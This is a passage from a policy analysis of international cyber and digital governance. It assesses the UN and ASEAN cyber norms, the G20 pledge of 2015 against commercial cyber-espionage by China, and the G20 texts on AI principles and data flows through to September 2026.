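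The UN directory also has the best figures on whether contacts reply. By 2025 about 120 states had named roughly 300 contacts, according to Pleil, and 60 to 70 per cent of contacts replied to test messages in June and December 2024. About 62 per cent of UN members are listed, so if 65 per cent of contacts reply, an official who writes to one contact in a randomly chosen member state would get an answer about 40 per cent of the time. Writing to two contacts would raise this to about 55 per cent if each replied independently of the other, but an office that ignores one message will probably ignore the next. Real enquiries may also get fewer replies, because a test message requires only an acknowledgement, while a real enquiry might be about whether the other state's intelligence service was responsible for an incident.

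In March 2025 UN bodies ran a first exercise in which contacts used the directory in a simulated incident. Neither Pleil nor Dominioni describes the directory being used in a real incident. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, one delegation was still proposing the directory's "continued operationalization" as a topic for discussion in 2026.

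### From eleven norms to national law

ASEAN's adoption of the UN norms is a better test of policy, because laws are public. In 2018 its leaders committed to putting the norms into practice, and its cybersecurity ministers endorsed all eleven that September. Officials adopted a regional action plan in November 2021 and finished a checklist of practical steps in September 2024.

The strongest evidence for a change in policy is the list of national laws in ASEAN's cyber security strategy for 2026 to 2030 (ASEAN, 2026). One of the eleven norms is that states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Six members have laws or regulations that do so: Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines have drafts or pending bills, and the list does not include Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

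Some of these rules began too early to be credited to ASEAN. Singapore and Viet Nam passed their laws in the first half of 2018, before the ministers' endorsement, and Thailand had been drafting its law for years before it passed in 2019. ASEAN could have influenced the later rules in Indonesia in 2022 and in Brunei and Malaysia in 2024. But governments outside ASEAN were doing the same, with EU rules in 2016, a Chinese law in force from 2017 and an Australian one in 2018, and a rise in attacks on hospitals, ports and banks gave all these governments a reason to act. Governments would want to follow the norm on protecting infrastructure anyway, since it covers their own power stations. The norm against damaging other countries' infrastructure is harder to follow, and a domestic law on protection does not restrain a state's own hackers.

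ASEAN's own scorecard is less informative than the laws. It reports that 17 of the 19 initiatives in ASEAN's previous strategy were complete by June 2025. Officials completed the one on norms by writing the action plan's table of activities. One of the two unfinished initiatives was a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, which required governments to agree on joint action.

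Training and money may have done more. By July 2025, a Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials, and a centre in Singapore had trained 2,033. This fits Jones and Jenne's argument that ASEAN's members often lack the means to cooperate more than the will. ASEAN's computer emergency response teams also started a regional centre in 2024, with its own channel for sharing information on threats. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* describes the channel's first use, in a drill.

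### Which body did the work

UN experts wrote the norms, and ASEAN turned them into a plan and a checklist. The ARF added little. In the Manila plan of 2026, ministers still listed adopting a common set of voluntary norms as a task. Three ASEAN states co-sponsored the self-assessment tool that Russia objected to in April 2024, and five months later ASEAN finished its own checklist. ASEAN, the smaller group, could act because Russia is not a member. But the United States and China are not members either, so ASEAN's checklist cannot commit the three states whose hackers other states fear most.

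Pleil similarly concludes that the ARF does not seem to be a priority for many of its participants, and that Southeast Asian governments trust ASEAN more. She also argues that counting outputs understates the value of confidence measures, because keeping officials in contact during a period of tension is useful even if nothing else comes of it. That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the ARF's low attendance. Delegates from only six countries, including the host, Russia, attended the 2024 meeting in Moscow in person, and several of the visitors worked at embassies in the city.

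The directory is the one case in which the ARF may have influenced a larger body. Pleil reproduces the ARF's 2019 steps for making and answering an enquiry and the steps UN members adopted in 2023, and they match word for word. UN members had agreed to build on regional experience, and Australia and Malaysia were among the most frequent speakers in the UN talks on confidence building. Both texts could instead have borrowed from an older one. If UN delegates took the steps from the ARF, comparing ARF participants with other states would not show this contribution, because by 2025 about 120 states had contacts in the UN directory, which used the same procedure.

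## Does a pledge restrain conduct? The G20 promise on commercial cyber-espionage

At their summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015, the G20's leaders pledged that no country should hack foreign companies to steal secrets for its own firms. This is harder than using the ARF's directory, which takes only a phone call, because a government that profits from such theft has to give up those gains. The pledge therefore tests whether a forum without powers can restrain anyone. Almost all the evidence is about China, which by some estimates was responsible for over half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage.

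### From indictments to a pledge

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant, which FireEye soon bought, published evidence that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had been stealing companies' secrets for years. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded. US pressure on China weakened a few months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about America's own spying. It resumed in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking.

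In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and bar business with them. By late August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the hacking issue would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship if not resolved", as Adam Segal, a cyber policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation.

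China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington the following week. On 25 September he and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) reports that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for commerce and hacking for national security, although experts and officials from the two countries had argued about it for years in Track 1.5 talks. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold regular ministerial meetings and set up a hotline.

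American allies wanted the same promise. Britain got one in October 2015 and Australia in April 2017, and Germany negotiated its own. The G20 (2015) adopted the clause in its communiqué of 16 November 2015, affirming that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of helping companies compete. Obama told reporters that the United States had drafted the clause, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

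The clause does not cover spying for national security. Earlier in 2015 the US government had discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of its employees. American officials suspected China, but the theft would not have broken the pledge, because its likely purpose was to identify people with access to secrets. Political scientist Jon Lindsay (2016) points out that governments may still spy on private firms to support their defence industry or prepare for trade talks. According to the Snowden documents, the United States had itself spied on European trade negotiators and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. It said that it did not pass such information to American firms, so by its own account the clause it wrote did not require it to change its conduct.

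### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the most detailed count of Chinese hacking in those years. It draws on the company's records from February 2013 to May 2016, which came from clients it had investigated or protected. FireEye found 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 hit American organisations and 80 hit organisations in 25 other countries.

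The analysts then plotted how many break-ins were active in each month. There were about 60 in February 2013, more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Segal and to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The analysts must have counted a break-in again in every month that the intruder stayed inside the network, since there were only 262 break-ins in forty months.

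The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge did not start it. The numbers dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. The pledge may have prolonged the decline, but the chart can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how far the numbers would have dropped without it.

The chart's counts for the last few months are probably too low, because victims often discover intruders late. The median delay was 146 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2015, so some break-ins from early 2016 would still have been undiscovered when FireEye published its report that June. This delay cannot account for a decline that had begun two years earlier.

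Some groups kept hacking companies. Thirteen broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and one hacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 onwards without changing its tools. FireEye described ten recent corporate cases, one of which involved four firms connected with semiconductors. In several cases the intruders had collected files, apparently to send them out, but FireEye did not report seeing a company's files leave the network in any of the ten. The hackers may have been holding back, or their victims may have caught them in time.

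### Three findings of breach

Two years later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, worked with American and German researchers to check whether China had kept its promises to the three countries. Segal, who wrote the American part, says in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that the researchers used public reports and interviews with officials and security companies. They concluded that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach of its agreements" with all three countries.

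The evidence is uneven. ASPI's summary, The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), cites a survey in which 53 per cent of German companies reported being victims of cyber-espionage, but it does not attribute those cases to China. For Australia, it cites an attack on a university and a British official's account of one company's losses in 2012, five years before China made its promise to Australia. The American evidence is stronger because Segal could trace a change in who was hacking, with much of the industrial spying moving from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He also argued that researchers should judge the pledge by the harm to the American economy instead of the number of attacks, since a few well-chosen thefts may do more damage than many careless ones.

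The US Trade Representative had reached the same conclusion in March 2018, after investigating Chinese trade practices. Its report described a Chinese policy of hacking American firms that had lasted more than a decade and was continuing. In 2012, for example, a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to help it in negotiations. President Trump cited the hacking and three other practices when he ordered tariffs on China in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register (2018).

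Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's military, was less convinced by the same report. She wrote in The Strategist that most of the thefts it described, including those from the manufacturers SolarWorld and Westinghouse, took place before 2015. Those earlier thefts show that China had a policy of commercial theft, but not that it broke its pledge. Trump's officials also needed a finding against China as the legal basis for tariffs, which is a reason to check the dates in the report closely.

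In a second article, *Careful what you wish for* (CNAS, 2018), Kania argued that there was little evidence of obvious breaches, partly because the wording makes them hard to prove. An accuser has to show that the hackers worked for the state, that the government knew what they were doing, that they took commercial secrets, and that they meant to help companies compete. Kania suspected that the word "knowingly" had encouraged Beijing to keep its hackers at arm's length.

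Intent is the hardest of these to prove. FireEye often saw groups take data, such as navigation technology, that would be equally useful to an army and a manufacturer, and it could not tell which had received it. The two sides also define national security differently. China's concept explicitly includes economic security, so an official in Beijing could sincerely regard the theft of a chip design as permitted. In the penalty calculation for the power-grid game, three steps that were each 80 per cent likely gave the victim a 51 per cent chance of responding. If proving intent is a fourth step that is also 80 per cent likely, the chance drops to 41 per cent, too low to deter a violation in that game.

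### Why the numbers fell

The decline that FireEye found has several possible causes, and their dates rule some of them out as its origin.

| Possible cause | Date | Could it have started the fall in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's campaign against corruption | From January 2013 | Yes |
| Charges against five PLA officers | May 2014 | Yes, and it is the closest in time |
| Sanctions order and threats | April to September 2015 | No |
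| Obama-Xi understanding | September 2015 | No |
| G20 clause | November 2015 | No |
| New PLA command for cyber operations | December 2015 | No, though planning may have begun earlier |

The first two probably worked together. Some PLA hackers had been using military equipment after hours to steal secrets and sell them, which made them an obvious target for an anti-corruption campaign. Lindsay cites a Washington Post report that in the months after the indictments the military began to dismantle its commercial spying and cracked down on this moonlighting. The charges were unlikely to frighten the five officers, who were out of reach of American courts. But Kania suggests that exposure could also have mattered because China's leaders may not have known how much their hackers were doing, or how easily foreigners could trace it.

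The new command, the Strategic Support Force, brought most of the PLA's hackers under the central leadership and directed them towards preparing for war, which may explain why the PLA did not later return to industrial espionage. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it is the most likely reason that Xi accepted the American distinction in September 2015, after China had rejected it for years.

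The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Lindsay predicted in January 2016 that the G20 norm would reduce amateurish spying and encourage better concealment, and the Ministry of State Security is more skilled than the PLA at avoiding detection. But concealment would have to have improved enormously to explain the whole decline. If FireEye was detecting 70 per cent of active break-ins in April 2014, when it found 70, the true number was 100. For the true number still to have been 100 in May 2016, when FireEye found fewer than five, its detection rate would have had to fall below 5 per cent. If the rate had only halved, the true number would still have fallen to about 14. The number of break-ins therefore seems to have fallen sharply, but it is less clear that the value of what the hackers stole fell as much.

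### What the G20 added

China had already made the promise to Washington and London before the G20 met. The September wording did not limit the promise to American victims, so on paper Xi had already renounced commercial theft from anyone. The G20's obvious addition was the sixteen other countries then in the group, which also accepted the rule. They included France, Japan, South Korea and Russia, all of which Lindsay lists as having practiced economic espionage in the past. Researchers have concentrated on China, so there is little evidence on whether the G20 text changed what those four did.

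The G20 text also leaves out "knowingly", so a government cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know what its contractors were doing. This makes the G20 promise slightly stricter than the bilateral one, though Burke calls the two texts almost identical and they do match on most points. The difference has had little practical importance because no G20 body is responsible for applying the promise.

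The bilateral deal had better arrangements for follow-up. American and Chinese ministers met in December 2015 and agreed on guidelines for requesting help with cybercrime. They held a joint exercise in the spring of 2016, and by August the Chinese side reported that the hotline was running. The G20 clause came with no meetings, reports or deadlines, although the leaders did arrange monitoring elsewhere in the same communiqué, where they asked the World Trade Organization and two other bodies to go on reporting on trade restrictions. *The 2015 G20 Antalya Summit Commitments* (Bracht 2015) counts 113 commitments from the summit, including this clause.

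The G20 does not name and shame its members, so Fergus Hanson of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposed at the time that its business forum, the Business 20, or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publish regular figures on state-backed commercial hacking, to which leaders could then respond. Neither did so. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) reports that Indonesia, India and Brazil, which held the G20 presidency in turn from 2022 to 2024, left the subject off the agenda.

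The pledge was still useful to governments accusing China. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies. Australia joined in blaming China and cited both the G20 commitment and its own 2017 agreement. A smaller country can more safely accuse a rival of breaking a rule the whole G20 accepted than of breaking a promise made to it alone. China denied the charges and, as far as outsiders could tell, did not change its conduct.

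### Accusations since 2018

American prosecutors have continued to bring cases, and many involve contractors, as one would expect from Kania's reading of "knowingly". In July 2020 they charged two men with hacking hundreds of victims over a decade, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the Ministry of State Security. In March 2025 they charged twelve people, eight of whom worked for a Chinese company called i-Soon. The company allegedly broke into some networks on official orders and others on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to dozens of security and police bureaus. If that is true, the state regularly bought data from thefts it had not ordered. But most of i-Soon's alleged victims were dissidents, news organisations and governments, so much of that case falls outside the G20 clause.

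Few of the accused reach a courtroom. Priyandita and Hogeveen, writing for ASPI, slightly overstate the problem when they say that only the United States has been willing to prosecute foreign hackers for commercial theft, and that it has failed to extradite those it charged. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman accused of directing the theft of American military aircraft designs, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 after his arrest in Canada. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a man whom the United States accused of hacking universities for Covid-19 research on Chinese orders. But such arrests depend on the suspect travelling to a country that will cooperate, which careful hackers avoid.

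Priyandita and Hogeveen report that cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. An earlier report in the same series, published in late 2022, found that reported cases had tripled since 2015. These counts are hard to compare with FireEye's because they cover many states and grow whenever governments and companies become more willing to report attacks. The US State Department, which has an interest in the subject, paid for the project. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it does not show how much China's theft increased.

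A penalty deters hacking only if a government expects to escape it by not hacking. Trump's tariffs punished a long list of Chinese practices at once, so China could not have expected to remove them by restraining its hackers alone. The 2015 sanctions order was better suited to deterring hacking, but in 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was still urging wider use of it in *China's Cyber Capabilities*. The United States, which wrote the G20 clause, could have raised the subject again as G20 president in 2026, but none of its four working groups is devoted to cyber security.

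### What each view can claim

The evidence on cause weakens the case that the pledge reduced Chinese commercial cyber-espionage. The decline began before the pledge and extended to countries that had no agreement with China. Indictments and military reform explain it at least as well. The promise was also easy to make, and China benefited considerably from it by avoiding the sanctions Obama had threatened.

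Most of this case therefore supports the sceptics. Beijing agreed when refusing looked likely to bring sanctions, and it had little reason to keep its word once that threat receded. If Obama would otherwise have imposed sanctions, the promise also spared China a real penalty. The sceptics' account does not explain as well why the PLA's commercial hacking fell before any sanctions order existed, since a few indictments were a weak penalty. Exposure of the hacking seems to have mattered too, either because it embarrassed China's leaders or because they learned something new from it.

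Burke mentions an explanation that would suit sceptics, that Xi saw the understanding as a personal deal with Obama that ended when Obama left office, but the dates do not support this well. China made its agreement with Australia in April 2017 and reaffirmed the American one that October, nine months into Trump's presidency. Both were further promises, though, so they show only that China still thought the pledge worth repeating.

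The best evidence for socialisation is a concern with image. Early in 2016 Major General Hao Yeli, a former deputy head of the PLA department for electronic warfare and offensive cyber operations, wrote that China's cyber forces needed a more positive image and had to counter the presumption that they mainly stole intellectual property. Johnston's account of social influence would predict this concern, but it is one officer's opinion. China's denials are weaker evidence. A government that hides a breach acknowledges the norm, but China had denied such hacking in the same terms in 2013, before the norm existed.

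Xi also reinterpreted the norm. In a speech in December 2015 he condemned the theft of trade secrets together with "cyber surveillance", which most listeners would have taken as a reference to the United States. This fits Acharya's idea of localisation well. Xi adopted the foreign norm by joining it to a Chinese complaint, which made it easier to accept and harder for Washington to use.

The conditional view explains the contrast within the bilateral deal. The hotline and the guidelines for requesting help, which both sides could use against ordinary criminals, were working within a year. The promise to forgo useful secrets had much less effect. The conditional view also suggests that the G20 might have helped by agreeing on what evidence an accuser should publish, or on a list of technologies whose theft members would presume to be commercial. But a government that meant to continue stealing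 would have tried to keep that list short. Regular OECD figures of the kind Hanson proposed would have needed less agreement and given researchers a baseline for the other members whose conduct after Antalya is largely unstudied.

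## Does agreed wording last and reach national policy? G20 texts on data and AI

Later G20 hosts let the Antalya promise on espionage drop off the agenda, but ministers and leaders kept returning to two pieces of wording from Japan's 2019 presidency: a set of principles on artificial intelligence and the phrase "data free flow with trust". Both ask governments to do something about their own rules, so any effect should be visible in national law. Seven years of later G20 documents can also show whether repeating wording makes it harder to drop.

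### Principles borrowed from the OECD

G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and, in an annex to their statement, supported five non-binding AI principles on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability (G20, 2019). Under the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Their makers and operators should manage risks at every phase and keep records that let others trace how a system reached its results. Under human-centred values, they should build in safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which roughly means that a person can take over a decision from the system. Ministers only took note of five accompanying recommendations on national policy, rather than supporting them.

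The OECD had adopted the same principles on 22 May, less than three weeks earlier. Thirteen of the G20's nineteen countries had already endorsed them there, including Argentina and Brazil, which are not OECD members. The G20 therefore added six governments: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China and Russia accepted a text written mostly by rich democracies, which was a real convergence in wording. It demanded little of them, though, because the principles are not binding and many of the measures in them need only be "appropriate to the context".

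Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, trace how later summits treated the principles. In 2020 leaders acknowledged a collection of national policies that advanced them. In 2021 they promised to put the principles into practice with small companies in mind. Raina and Batra record nothing for 2022, but in 2023 leaders reaffirmed the principles and named safety and human oversight among the issues they had to address. Leaders did so again in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. However, Kirton (2025) notes in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* that the US government, which took over the presidency eight days later, boycotted that summit.

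A national policy in the 2020 collection can advance a G20 principle without having been influenced by it. Canada and China had national AI strategies in 2017, and France and Germany had them in 2018. Japan's government adopted its own human-centred AI principles in March 2019, so Japanese ideas probably shaped the G20 text more than the reverse. In China, a government-appointed expert committee published national principles on 17 June 2019, eight days after Tsukuba. They overlap with the G20's on fairness, privacy and safety, but the committee is unlikely to have drafted them in eight days.

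The best evidence of copying concerns the definition of an AI system that opened the OECD's text. In January 2021 the US Congress wrote almost the same sentence into its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The OECD revised the definition in 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty followed the new version closely the next year. Policy converged here on a point where everyone gains from using the same words, since a company selling in several markets would like "AI system" to mean the same thing in each. But this convergence can't be credited to the G20, because its ministers left the definition out of their annex.

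### Data free flow with trust

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" at the World Economic Forum in January 2019. The idea is that companies should be able to send data across borders as long as governments protect privacy, security and intellectual property. At the Osaka summit that June, all the leaders promised to "encourage the interoperability of different frameworks", meaning national rules should work together even where they differ.

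A smaller group of 24 governments went further and signed a separate Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy, which launched an "Osaka Track" to advance WTO talks on electronic commerce. The EU, the United States and China signed, according to New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. India, Indonesia and South Africa did not.

Palit (2019), in *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20*, attributes India's refusal mainly to its government's belief that personal data is safe only if it stays in the country. Money was also at stake. Earlier that month, India and South Africa had urged WTO members to end their ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software, and had cited Indonesia's policies in support. None of the three countries was taking part in the WTO talks. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesia, which was still working out its own e-commerce rules, abstained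 over data protection concerns but stressed that it had joined the leaders' declaration.

Palit thought India was wrong to stay out of the Osaka Track, because joining would not have meant agreeing with its results and India could have influenced the rules. He also noted that China had committed to less than its signature suggested, since it wanted more discussion before WTO members brought data flows into the talks.

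The laws that followed do not divide neatly between signers and non-signers.

| Member | Signed? | What its government did next |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Passed laws on data security and personal information in 2021, and from 2022 required official reviews before many data exports. Relaxed the reviews in 2024 |
| Russia | Yes | Kept its 2015 rule that companies store Russians' personal data in Russia, and added heavy fines in December 2019 |
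| United States | Yes | Withdrew its support for data-flow rules at the WTO in 2023, and since April 2025 has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive data to China, Russia and a few others |
| India | No | Drafted a bill in 2019 to keep sensitive data at home, dropped it, and in 2023 passed a law allowing transfers except to countries it names |
| Indonesia | No | In October 2019 let most private companies store data abroad, and in 2022 set conditions for sending personal data out |
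| South Africa | No | Brought its privacy law largely into force in 2020, allowing transfers where protection continues |

If anything, most of the governments that signed in Osaka tightened their rules, and most of those that did not sign loosened theirs. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the non-signers had started out more restrictive in some respects. India, for example, still requires payment companies to keep their data in the country under a 2018 order.

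The wider trend also went against "data free flow with trust". Measures requiring companies to keep data in the country rose from 67 in 2017 to 144 in 2021, and the number of countries with such measures rose from 35 to 62, according to figures quoted by the Global Solutions Initiative. Some of that increase came before the 2019 Osaka summit, and it might have been larger without the G20's efforts. But the text that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 has no rule on the free flow of data, which the Osaka Track's sponsors had wanted most. Tan (2025), in *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, still described national approaches as fragmented and looked to the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, to put the idea into practice.

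The phrase "data free flow with trust" survived into September 2026, when G20 ministers used it in a promise to share information about supply chains. They also agreed to address "unnecessary data localization mandates", meaning rules that force companies to keep data in the country. Even if India and Indonesia both accepted this wording, it may not be a large step for them, because any government that requires local storage presumably thinks it necessary.

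### India's own model

A host can also use the presidency to promote something it has already built. India did this in 2023 with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as identity checks and instant payments, that agencies and companies use to build their own services. India runs its identity and payment systems on a huge scale. That September the leaders welcomed a G20 framework for digital public infrastructure, NDTV reported.

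The term caught on inside the G20. Under Brazil's presidency, the digital ministers discussed it in Maceió (G20, 2024), and South Africa made it one of its digital priorities in 2025. Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026) follows the agenda through the four presidencies from Indonesia to South Africa. All four were held by large developing countries, several of which had similar systems to show. The term does not appear in the ministers' texts of September 2026, which were written under an American chair.

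There is much less reason to think that the G20 spread the systems. Brazil launched its instant payment service in 2020. Morocco and the Philippines, which are not G20 members, had chosen open-source identity software developed in India well before 2023. India and Singapore linked their payment systems in February 2023, seven months before the summit. The framework may have helped later projects, perhaps by making them easier to finance. A government or development bank citing the framework in a contract would be evidence of this.

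### How the G20 Research Group keeps score

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tried to measure whether G20 members keep their commitments. After each summit it selects a sample of commitments, such as 19 of the 128 made in Osaka, and its analysts search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite (Lopez and Popova, 2020, *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Final Compliance Report*).

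The group converts an average score *S* into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1). On the Osaka promise about data frameworks, fourteen members got +1 for full compliance and six got 0 for partial compliance, so the average was 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, or 85 per cent. The percentages make compliance look better than it is, because the result would be 50 per cent even if every member had complied only partly. For the 2024 Rio summit, the average over all 13 commitments was 0.40, reported as 70 per cent. Twenty members could reach that score if eight complied fully and twelve partly.

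| Summit | Digital commitment | Average score | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antalya, 2015 | Bridge the digital divide | +0.10 | 55 |
| Osaka, 2019 | Encourage interoperable frameworks for data | +0.70 | 85 |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Cooperate on AI and discuss its governance | +1.00 | 100 |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency | +0.57 | 79 |

The Antalya score comes from Scott, Wang and Rakhmangulov's *2015 G20 Antalya Summit Final Compliance Report* (2016), and the Rio score from Wu and Kaur's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). Kirton (2026) reports in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* that, over a longer period, members' compliance averaged 75 per cent across 19 assessments of digital commitments, against 71 per cent across 447 assessments of all kinds.

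The scores in the table fit Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements, though they do not form a trend because each summit promised something different. Members did worst on closing the digital divide, which takes money and years of building, and best on AI, where they promised to cooperate and hold further discussions. All twenty members got +1 on the AI promise, but under the scoring rules even a statement of support could count as cooperation.

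How analysts awarded the points matters more than the averages. On data frameworks, a member needed one relevant step at home and one abroad to earn +1. India earned its +1 partly for the 2019 bill that would have made companies store sensitive data in India, according to Lopez and Popova. That bill would have restricted the flow of data, so there was a case for −1 on the group's own scale. Indonesia earned its +1 partly for a national standard for payment codes, which its central bank had been planning before the summit. China, which signed the Osaka Declaration, got 0. Australia's +1 rested partly on an audit that found its government would probably miss its target for making official systems work together.

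These scores cannot show that the G20 caused governments to act. Analysts count only actions taken after the summit, but many of those actions were already under way before it. Analysts also do not score countries outside the G20. Argentina earned its point on AI partly for a UN General Assembly resolution that every UN member accepted by consensus in March 2024, so Norway or Kenya could have received the same credit. The scores also do not separate a G20 promise from other reasons for acting, such as a trade deal or an election pledge.

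With fairly little extra work, the group's analysts could score a few comparable non-members, such as Spain, Singapore and Switzerland, on the same promises, and score every country for the year before the summit as well. If members improved more than non-members after a summit, that would be some evidence that the summit was the cause. For now, the research is useful for finding out what governments did and when a member stops trying. The United States came last on the Rio commitments, at 27 per cent.

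### Chapel Hill, September 2026

The American presidency of 2026 was the hardest test so far of whether G20 wording lasts. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Stan argues that governments use agreed G20 language as a reference point when they act at home, but the record of data free flow with trust gives little support for that.

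The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, proposed a set of "Carolina Principles" and, in his prepared remarks, asked countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", Gulf Daily News reported. Ministers adopted the principles and a longer statement the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS (2026). However, the United States had left South Africa out of the G20 during its presidency, and the texts were issued only in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

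News reports overstated what Washington obtained. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The adopted version, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has no such clause. Ministers agreed to apply existing rules "where appropriate", to focus new regulation on gaps, and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies while still allowing international discussions. The reporters may have relied on a briefing or an earlier draft. Objections from Canada or the EU, which had set up its own AI Office in 2024, may have led to the clause's removal, but no one has published the drafts that would settle this.

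On safety and human oversight, the two years compare as follows. The right-hand column covers the Carolina Principles and the ministers' statement.

| Subject | AI principles, 2019 | Chapel Hill texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI systems should be safe throughout their lives, even under misuse | AI should be "secure and trustworthy". The word "safety" appears once, for a kind of data that AI can help compare |
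| Human oversight | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | No clause, though innovation should be "human-centric" |
| Risk management | Systematic, at every phase of a system's life | "Appropriate" in supervised trials, and "risk-based approaches" by sector |
| Records | Developers and operators keep data and decisions traceable | No clause |
| Challenge | People harmed by a decision can contest it | No clause |
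| Accountability | Developers and operators answer for how systems work | A condition for using AI in public services |

Ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". This is an odd test for frontier AI, since a dangerous model might harm people who are not its customers.

The comparison needs two qualifications. First, the Carolina Principles cover all emerging technologies and address governments, while the 2019 principles cover AI and mostly address the people who build and run it. A text written for legislators would naturally contain less about traceable data. Second, the 2019 ministers also wanted innovation, including trial schemes that relax rules for new products, so the later text extends the earlier one's support for innovation. Even so, ministers who wanted to keep the safety part could have done so in a sentence.

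The G20 (2026) statement still acknowledged the group's "previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles", and a companion text on skills does much the same. This wording is weaker than in earlier years, when leaders said they were guided by the principles or reaffirmed them. Believers in socialisation can point out that the host kept the reference despite having little sympathy for AI regulation. The sceptics' case is stronger, because the statement named the principles but dropped their content. The same president led the United States in 2019 and 2026, so a change of party does not explain the difference, but his administration's priorities had changed.

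The host's influence went beyond AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reports that two delegates told the South China Morning Post that American negotiators had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the draft leaders' declaration. Both spoke anonymously and were unhappy with the American approach. The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

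### Where the wording is still growing

The OECD's AI principles became more detailed while the G20's were losing detail. In May 2024 OECD governments, including the United States, revised the text that the G20 had borrowed. The new version includes human oversight and a call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD could do this because it has a permanent staff and standing committees that return to the same text, whereas each G20 host starts with its own agenda.

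This evidence best fits the conditional view. Wording lasted where people had built on it, as legislators did with the definition of an AI system, and an organisation with staff, the OECD, kept it up to date. But the OECD reaches fewer of the governments that matter most for an agreement on AI than the G20 does. G20 ministers never updated their annex, so through the G20, China, India and Russia have accepted the 2019 phrase about human determination but not the OECD's later clause about shutting down a dangerous system.

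## Do unofficial cyber talks reach official policy? Track 1.5 dialogues

G20 ministers publish their agreements, so anyone can check whether the wording lasts. Track 1.5 talks, where officials and experts meet in private, often produce only a one-page press release. Supporters believe that officials take ideas home from these meetings and that some of those ideas become policy. Cyber security is a good test of this because unofficial talks have run alongside official UN negotiations since 2009.

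### Inside a dialogue

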